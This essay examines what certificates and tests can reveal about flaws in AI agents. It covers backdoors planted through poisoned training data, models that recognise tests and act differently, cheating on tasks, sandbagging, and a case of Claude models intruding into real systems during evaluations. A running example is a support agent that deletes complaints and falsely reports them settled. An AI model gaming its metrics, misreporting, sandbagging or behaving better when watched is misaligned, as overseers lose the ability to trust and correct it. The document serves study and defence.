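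The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, but the researchers also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters from a genuine document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce gibberish.

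To see whether this had worked, the researchers had the models continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to the *i*-th token, given the tokens before it. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable and has a low perplexity, while random tokens have a very high one. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

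The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the models with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a more worrying backdoor. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished model from Meta, on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard ability tests as models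 trained on clean data. They also mostly refused when the researchers used a similar phrase instead.

An ordinary security examination would find nothing here, because the training code worked as its programmers intended and nobody had to break into a server or alter a file. Testers who talk to the model could find the backdoor if they happened to type the trigger. But if the trigger is a random string of ten letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a near miss probably won't give them a hint.

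This doesn't mean that 250 web pages could make the shop's agent hand out refunds. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive a commercial model's safety training, and earlier research on the question is inconclusive. In another of their experiments, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. A backdoor that makes an agent take harmful actions might also require many more documents. But the simple case is enough for judging security certificates, because these models had a fault that no inspection of the surrounding software could have revealed.

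### Certificates for AI

For ISO/IEC 42001, the certification body examines a company's management system for AI, meaning its policies, division of responsibilities, and procedures for assessing risks. The certificate doesn't mean that an AI system is safe. If the developer has a procedure for testing each new version of the agent on 5,000 conversations, the auditor can check that it ran them and dealt with the results, but doesn't have to talk to the agent. If none of the 5,000 involves a third complaint about the same order, the developer can follow its procedure perfectly and never find the failure.

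*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI, deals more directly with the technology. Its 13 principles run from a system's design to its disposal and include appropriate testing and evaluation, as well as monitoring of the system's behaviour. ETSI also has a companion document on how to assess conformity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, an earlier ETSI specification divided its own 13 principles into 72 trackable items.

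These principles could lead an assessor to the agent's failure, depending on the tests and the monitor. A monitor that counted open complaints would show an improvement every time the agent deleted one. ETSI also treats AI security as part of cybersecurity, and defines data poisoning as an attack in which someone introduces malicious data. No attacker caused the deletions, which the agent learned from the developer's own scoring, so an assessor who worked through a list of possible attacks could easily overlook them.

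AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's (AIUC) private standard for agents, includes much more behavioural testing. *Response to Consultation*, AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, reproduces the requirements as of July 2026. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC checks the developer's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests and then decides whether to issue the certificate. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is one such auditor, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

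At least every three months, testers try to manipulate the agent with prompt injection and other hostile inputs, and check for harmful answers, invented facts and answers outside its intended scope. They also test its tool calls, the commands through which it acts on other software, to see whether it takes unauthorised actions or opens restricted records. They run all these tests on the agent as a customer would use it. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled.

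AIUC gives a hypothetical example that closely resembles the shop's situation. An agent might attempt an unauthorised refund, so the developer restricts which payment tools it can use and how much it can pay out. Testers then try to get the agent to exceed its authority, and the report records what they found, how the developer fixed it, and whether the fix passed a new test. If the shop's support agent gave refunds to anyone who claimed to be the manager, this process would have a good chance of catching it.

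A security test would be much less likely to catch the deletions. The agent has permission to delete complaints, so a tool call that deletes one looks legitimate. To find the failure, a tester would have to write three times about one order and then check the database. If nobody thinks to do this, the agent will pass, and will probably pass again three months later. Frequent retests are a good way to detect changes in an agent, but they do little to reveal a failure that none of the tests triggers.

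None of AIUC-1's controls specifically mentions backdoors or poisoned training data, though the standard suggests that testers draw on NIST's classification of attacks, which includes poisoning. A thorough tester might therefore look for backdoors and poisoning. Checksums for model files are optional. For the gravest misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the main evidence is the underlying model developer's own test results. On these points, the certificate relies on the kind of self-assessment that an outside examination is supposed to improve on.

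AIUC, which discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, says that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If a hundred shops buy agents that passed the same tests, the agents may all have the same undiscovered failure.

BSI launched three further schemes on 14 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, one covers high-risk biometric systems and follows the EU AI Act's Annex VII procedure. This scheme is a pilot until BSI becomes a notified body, and it wouldn't apply to the support agent in any case.

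BSI's scheme for large language models includes behavioural tests. BSI runs the finished application with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards, and can measure whether its answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. These tests could well reveal that the agent gets the shop's returns policy wrong. But if a tester happened to complain three times, the agent would send a polite, relevant message falsely saying that the matter was settled. A tester who judged only the text might give that message a good score.

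In the third scheme, BSI assesses how well a developer identifies and controls the risks of a particular product, using a NIST framework and an ISO/IEC standard for managing AI risks. A successful developer receives a technical report, a certificate and the right to display BSI's Mark of Trust. An experienced assessor might look at how the developer scored the agent in training and ask whether the agent could cheat. But if neither the assessor nor the developer thinks to ask this, there is no control on complaint deletion to assess, and the agent passes this scheme too.

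### Failures and tests compared

The table gives a rough judgement of what each examination can find. "Tests" means that examiners try to find the failure directly, and "safeguards" means that they check measures meant to prevent it. "If listed" means that the result depends on whether the company included the risk or the system in the examination. "Chance" means that examiners run the agent and might come across the failure, but have no method for finding it.

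| Examination | Theft of weights | Software flaw | Prompt injection | Backdoor | Action outside the assigned task | Rare harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code scanning | Safeguards | Tests | No | No | No | No |
| Penetration test | Tests | Tests | Tests, if listed | No | No | No |
| SOC 2 | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards, if listed | No | Safeguards, if listed | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards, if listed | No | No | No |
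| RAND's security levels | Tests, from level 2 | Tests, from level 2 | Some safeguards | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Safeguards, if listed | Safeguards, if listed | Safeguards, if listed | Safeguards, if listed | Safeguards, if listed | Safeguards, if listed |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards | Chance | Chance |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards | Tests | Tests | Chance | Tests | Chance |
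| BSI's language-model scheme | No | No | No | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| BSI's risk-management scheme | Safeguards, if listed | Safeguards, if listed | Safeguards, if listed | Safeguards, if listed | Safeguards, if listed | Safeguards, if listed |

The entries are not equally strong. A scanner can check every line of code for a known flaw, but AIUC's testers can check for actions outside the agent's task, such as deleting third complaints, only in the situations they set up. A rare harmful output is even harder to find, because a message that can provoke it may not do so every time.

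The best entry in the table for backdoors is "safeguards". A developer can filter its training data and record where the data came from, and an assessor can check that it did. These are sensible precautions, but they don't show whether a backdoor got through. To find out, someone would have to find the trigger or detect the backdoor inside the model.

### The flaw in Infineon's certified chips

Security certification misses flaws in ordinary products as well as in AI systems. One example is ROCA, a flaw in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips went into identity cards, laptops and other devices. Many of these products had certificates under Common Criteria or the American FIPS 140-2, two government-backed schemes in which independent laboratories examine security products. The flaw had existed since at least 2012, but a team led by researchers at Masaryk University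 in the Czech Republic made it public only in 2017. Estonia then had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

The flaw was in how the chips made keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains a number *N* = *p* × *q*, where *p* and *q* are large primes that the chip keeps secret. Anyone who works out *p* and *q* can impersonate the owner of the card. This is practically impossible if the chip picks its primes at random from a large enough set. But Infineon's software, presumably to save time, used only primes of the form

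*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of the first few dozen primes (or more, for longer keys), and *k* and *a* are random whole numbers. *M* was nearly as large as *p* itself, which left few possible values for *k*, and the remainder could take only some of the values below *M*. The chip was therefore choosing from far fewer primes than it should have. The researchers estimated that an attacker could break a common type of key, 2,048 bits long, with some tens of thousands of dollars' worth of rented computing.

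This case is embarrassing for third-party certification. The laboratories were independent and the schemes had government backing, yet for years nobody acted on a flaw in the chips' main function. A certificate does not guarantee ordinary software either.

But ROCA was much easier to deal with once somebody had found it. Primes of this form leave a recognisable pattern of remainders when *N* is divided by small primes, so anyone could check a public key almost instantly, without access to the chip. The cause was a single method of generating primes, and replacing it removed the flaw from new keys. Estonia updated its cards to use a different kind of key.

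Suppose the shop discovers that the agent deletes third complaints. It can reliably stop the deletions by removing the agent's permission to delete anything. But the agent learned to reduce the number of open complaints, and it may still do so by marking complaints as duplicates or talking customers into withdrawing them. The developer can also train the agent on examples in which it handles third complaints properly, but this won't show how it will handle a fourth complaint, or a third one written in French. Other shops have no equivalent of the pattern of remainders to check whether their own agents have the same habit.

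A backdoor is a bit more like ROCA, because once somebody publishes the trigger, anyone can try it on any model, but finding the trigger is difficult. Infineon's examiners had an advantage because the method for choosing primes was written down. They could have read it, worked out how few primes it allowed, and rejected the chip without generating any keys.

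## What a clean run of behavioural tests proves

The support agent has no written method for an examiner to read, so the examiner mostly has to run it on many inputs and judge what it does. Suppose the examiner runs it 3,000 times and sees no failures. This result is encouraging, and basic statistics can show how strong the evidence is.

### The rule of three

Assume that the agent fails with the same probability *p* on every run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean test would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians often draw the line at coincidences with a 5% chance, so the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test is the solution of

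(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a system passes all *n* test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the real rate were higher, *n* runs would show at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The real rate may well be much lower, or even zero. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

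After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A shop that has 500 conversations a day might see a failure every two days. If the developer's customers together run the agent a million times a day, the clean test is compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the examiner would need about three million clean runs.

All this assumes that the examiner notices every failure. If he notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If he reads only the agent's replies and never checks whether it deleted the complaint, he will miss every deletion, and no number of clean runs will put a bound on how often they happen.

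### The limits of testing aircraft software

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. They calculate that, at that rate, a test of one copy would have to run for over a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

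A program can have a failure rate even though software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain that a program's faults are present from the start, but the inputs that expose them arrive more or less at random.

Fixing faults as they turn up brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command-and-control system that engineers repaired after each failure. By the 40th failure, the engineers had tested the system for 22 times as long as the average time between failures it had reached by then. By the 130th, they had tested it for 70 times as long as the average it had then reached. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new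 fault, and it seems that only another long test can give confidence that it hasn't.

Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a clean test should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program and has seen it run for *t*₀ hours without failing,

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Likewise, if all we know about the support agent is that it got through 3,000 conversations without failing, we should expect about a 50% chance that it will fail at least once in the next 3,000.

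An observer can be more confident than this, but the extra confidence has to come from something other than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but are willing to test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe the program has those odds before they start testing. Littlewood and Strigini consider several sources for such a belief, including the developer's track record, redundant versions of the program and mathematical proof, and find that none of them justifies that much confidence.

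These arguments are about extremely low failure rates, and most uses of AI don't need a rate as low as one in a billion. AI developers can also test many more copies of a system at once than aircraft manufacturers can. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow tests of more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model. If a short conversation costs ten cents to run and check, three million cost $300,000, which a large company can afford. So a bound of one in a million is realistic for simple failures that a computer can check. It is much less realistic for an agent that works on one task for days, or for failures that only an expert can recognise.

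*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the international safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Some regulators have instead limited how much anyone may rely on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A plant that needs a lower risk must have separate safety mechanisms. The shop can also add a separate safeguard by requiring a person to approve every deletion.

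### Six intrusions in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) makes it possible to try the arithmetic on real failures. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. In six of the runs, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and four of these six affected the same organisation. (These are three of the four cases that Anthropic has disclosed, and each case may cover several runs.)

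Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had that chance of an intrusion, the chance of seeing none in a test of 3,000 runs would be

(1 − 6/141,006)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.128) ≈ 0.88

So a 3,000-run test would have had an 88% chance of showing no intrusions. Anthropic would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The 88% is only a rough figure because the runs were not interchangeable. Four of the intrusions happened in one scenario, where the fictional company the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. A test that used this scenario many times might have produced several intrusions, while one that left it out could have gone on much longer without any. If those four intrusions count as one event, there were three events in total, and a 3,000-run test has a 94% chance of missing all of them. The runs also involved different models,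 so one in 23,500 isn't the failure rate of any of them.

The intrusions were possible because a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open, although the prompts stated that there was no internet access. If Anthropic and its testing partner had sealed the environment correctly, a model that went looking for targets outside would have found nothing to attack, however many runs there were. With no intrusions in 141,006 runs, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 0.002% on the intrusion rate. That bound would have been correct for sealed environments, but it would not have been evidence of what the models would do with a live connection.

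A tester could instead search the records of a sealed test for attempted intrusions. But the models' task in these tests was to break into a computer, so an attempt might only show that the model was following instructions. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That is a reasonable account of the cause, but a customer would still want to know what the same model might do on an open network. Anthropic acknowledges that internet access makes a test more realistic but also lets a model do real damage.

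### Tests that differ from real use

The rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in use. They also point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Similarly, the same agent will fail more often at a shop whose deliveries often go missing than at one whose deliveries arrive on time, because the first shop will get more third complaints.

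Suppose that one conversation in 500 is a third complaint about the same order, and that the agent deletes 60% of these complaints. It then fails in 0.12% of conversations (0.2% × 60%). In a random sample of 3,000 real conversations, an examiner who checked the database would expect to find three or four deletions, and would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. But if he wrote the test conversations himself and never thought to complain three times, he would have no chance of finding a deletion, however many tests he ran.

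A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing on records of real conversations. This doesn't work for a new product with no records, and it only partly works for an agent, because someone has to simulate the customer's replies and the database as the conversation goes on.

Attackers are a more serious problem, because they choose their inputs. A backdoor triggered by ten random letters will almost never activate by accident, so a clean test correctly shows that it causes almost no failures in ordinary use. But whoever planted it can make the agent fail at will. Similarly, if only one random message in a million makes the agent fail, an attacker who finds such a message can keep sending it. The rule of three therefore bounds the rate of accidental failures, and a developer shouldn't use it to claim that a model resists attack.

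Examiners can also underestimate a model's dangerous abilities, such as hacking, because they prompt it badly. If an examiner gives the model ten minutes, a vague instruction and no tools, 3,000 failed attempts to break into a server show only that the model can't do it under those conditions. A criminal might give the same model a week, good tools and detailed advice. Developers can narrow this gap by testing under conditions that favour the model. Anthropic, for instance, runs its hacking tests without the safeguards of its released products, to measure what the underlying model can do. But nobody can be sure of having found the best prompt, so the test results give only a lower limit on the model's ability.

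### Models that recognise a test

Even if the test inputs are perfectly representative, the model may behave differently from how it would in normal use because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test.

A model's unprompted remarks about being evaluated can be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute also asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned an evaluation without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.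 Someone relying on these unprompted remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

For this reason, low rates of spontaneous remarks about being tested aren't very reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models whose weights anyone can download, at least 93.9% of 3,000 outputs contained no sign of awareness. The models may not have recognised the test, or may have recognised it and not mentioned it.

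Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested is becoming more common. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report that accompanies a new model) that the model mentions evaluations significantly more than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity indicated suspicion of a test in about 29% of test transcripts.

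Whether models then behave differently matters more for certification, and the results are mixed. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers in India gave ten mostly older models a rule to follow. They told the models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The difference between the two conditions in how often a model followed the rule ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points.

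peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often two recent Claude models cheated on a task that offered a tempting shortcut. When the prompt also stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had small effects at most.

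OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the same models' behaviour in roughly similar real use. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

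This is probably because many models misunderstood what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test and real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, their result means that an examiner can't simply assume that a model behaves better in tests and lower its score to compensate.

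If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, the rule of three can at least show how much this might matter. Suppose it behaves perfectly in the share *r* of runs that it recognises, and behaves as usual in the rest. Then only (1 − *r*)*n* runs are informative, and the upper bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3/((1 − *r*)*n*)

At a recognition rate of 45.5%, as for Opus 4.6, the bound for a 3,000-run test rises from 0.1% to 0.18%. At 83.7%, the highest rate in OpenAI's study, it rises to 0.61%. A developer could offset this increase with more runs. But the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test. If it always recognises the scenarios that could expose a particular failure, even a million runs of them won't show how it handles those situations in real use.

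### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The rule of three counts each run only as clean or failed, which discards information. Two messages may both get a safe answer in a test, even if the model would answer one dangerously once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures that a test is too small to show. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

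The method starts from the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. A tester can estimate this by sending the same query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. For a particular harmful answer, the tester can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token. The worst query among 1,000 will usually have a higher elicitation probability than the worst among 100, because a larger sample has more chances to include a bad one. The aim is to work out how fast this maximum grows with the number of queries.

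Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like the highest flood in a century, suggests a pattern. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

and expect the score of the worst query to rise along a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries increases. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

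Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line is straight, it will shrink by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 should reach about 2%. A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once might well have seen only safe answers.

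To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries seeking harmful instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

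Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The researchers also had a Claude model generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. They then measured how likely the model was to choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions under each prompt. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on questions where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. The researchers note that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in more open-ended situations.

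This method improves on counting clean runs because a developer can use it to predict failures that haven't happened yet. But the largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. A model that handles a million queries a day will handle 365 million in a year, over 100,000 times as many as in a 3,000-query test. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work at such scales but have not shown that it does.

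The method assumes that queries in use come from the same source as those in the test, so it doesn't cover the agent's third complaints if the test contains none. It also needs some sign of trouble in the test results to extrapolate from. A backdoor gives none, because the elicitation probability may be practically zero for every query without the trigger and nearly one for every query with it.

### What a pass is worth

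The shop mostly wants to know how likely an agent that passed is to be flawed anyway. This depends on the share of flawed models the test flags (its detection rate), its rate of false alarms, and how common flawed models were to begin with.

If 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous learned failure, a test with a detection rate of 30% flags 60 of the flawed models and passes the other 140. If it also raises a false alarm for 5% of the 800 sound models, it passes 760 of them. Of the 900 models that pass, 140 are flawed, or 15.6%, which is only slightly below the 20% before the test. With a detection rate of 90%, only 20 flawed models pass alongside the 760 sound ones, and the share falls to 2.6%.

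This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *f* is the share of flawed models before the test, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

P(flawed | pass) = *f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

The table gives the result for other starting points, still with 5% false alarms.

| Flawed before the test | Flawed after a pass, 30% detection rate | Flawed after a pass, 90% detection rate |
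|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 42.4% | 9.5% |

A test can have a high detection rate for one failure and a low one for another. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, and the examiner recognises it when it happens, a test of *n* runs has a detection rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 3,000-run test therefore detects 90% of models that fail once in 1,300 runs, but only 30% of those that fail once in 8,400. For failures as rare as the intrusions in Anthropic's review, it detects 12%, and the share of flawed models would fall from 20% before the test to 18.8% among those that pass.

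The starting share is hard to know, but Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that could help. If a developer's method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and there is no other evidence, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three sound models, this is four in five, which leaves a 20% chance that the next one is flawed. The formula assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that somebody would have noticed if the old ones were flawed, but nobody noticed the support agent's deletions.

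A failed test is informative too. If the detection rate is 30%, the test flags 60 flawed models and 40 sound ones, so a developer whose model fails can reasonably suspect a false alarm. The developer may be tempted to rerun the test, and if it keeps rerunning it until the model passes, the calculation no longer applies.

Examiners can measure a detection rate only on models they already know to be flawed, for example because a colleague planted the failures. Even then, they need many planted failures to get a precise estimate. If they find three out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

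## Looking inside a model and proving things about it

Besides the support agent's conversations, its developer has the model's weights and knows how the agent was trained. With the weights, the developer can record the numbers inside the model while the agent reads a complaint, change some of them, and see what happens. If examiners could use all this evidence to find learned failures reliably, they wouldn't need three million clean runs.

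### What an examiner can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an examiner who can only query a model will miss too much, especially backdoors. With white-box access, the examiner can also study the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and train it further to see what abilities emerge.

Casper and colleagues add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, the documentation, the source code and the results of the developer's own tests. This might be the most useful kind of access for examining the support agent. An examiner who read the training notes would learn that the developer had rewarded the agent for reducing the number of open complaints, and might ask whether the agent ever deleted any. He could then check the database without analysing the model's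 weights.

The developer has all of these kinds of access, which is an argument for self-certification. In early 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, developers did most evaluations of proprietary models themselves. As far as the public knew, the outsiders they invited got black-box access and limited documents. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also think developers can give outsiders much more access without risking a leak, for example through an interface that lets examiners run any analysis they want but not copy the weights.

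*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum that any audit needs, because they work on every kind of model and provide concrete evidence about how the system behaves. This is compatible with the case for more access, since an examiner who has the weights can still run the model.

### Probes and features

The simplest tool for looking inside a model is a probe. As the agent reads a message, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Call this list *h*. To build a probe for deception, a researcher gives the model many examples of honest and deceptive statements and records *h* for each. One basic method is to subtract the average list for the honest examples from the average for the deceptive ones:

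*v* = mean(*h*, deceptive) − mean(*h*, honest)

The result is a direction, *v*, along which the two groups differ. For a new message, the researcher calculates the score *v* · *h*, which is high if the activations look more like those of the deceptive examples. The researcher must also choose a threshold, usually by checking how high the scores get in ordinary conversations.

Probes can work very well on planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. Given one random input that sets off the backdoor and one that doesn't, such a probe scores the first higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger.

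But this kind of probe reacts when the model reads the trigger, so an examiner who doesn't know the trigger may see nothing unusual before the model goes on sale. The probe is more useful as a monitor afterwards, though even then it might not catch the support agent. When the agent tells a customer that the matter is settled, a deception probe will react only if something inside the model marks the statement as false. If the agent has learned to treat third complaints as duplicates, there may be no deception to detect.

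To use a probe, the researcher must decide in advance what to look for. Feature analysis is more open-ended. Since single neurons are so hard to interpret, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that feature for the current token. Training minimises

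‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding and the second penalises using many features at once, so most of the strengths end up at zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "late parcels". To check the label, they can turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

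*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, shows why this check is important. It examined models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with backdoors that made them continue English text in French or German when the prompt contained a fixed trigger phrase. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly from those without it, but these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off other features could suppress the change of language, and activating some of them could cause it without the trigger. The researchers knew the triggers from the start, so the study is better evidence that feature analysis can explain a backdoor than that it can find one.

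### Examiners against planted faults

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports such a game, using a model that had learned to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered this hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

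In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem. A sandbagging model conceals what it can do, so that a test underestimates its dangerous abilities. In a project led by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless a certain string of unused symbols came before the prompt. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces; indenting it by two restored Oak's full ability.

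The other three models were sound, but the red team had taught two of them odd habits to confuse the examiners. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning.

A blue team of similar size had the weights of all five models but was not told how the red team had trained them. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. In a further phase of up to 80 person-hours, it could also train the models. The table gives its estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

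| Model | Sandbagging? | Estimate after the first phase | Estimate after the training phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

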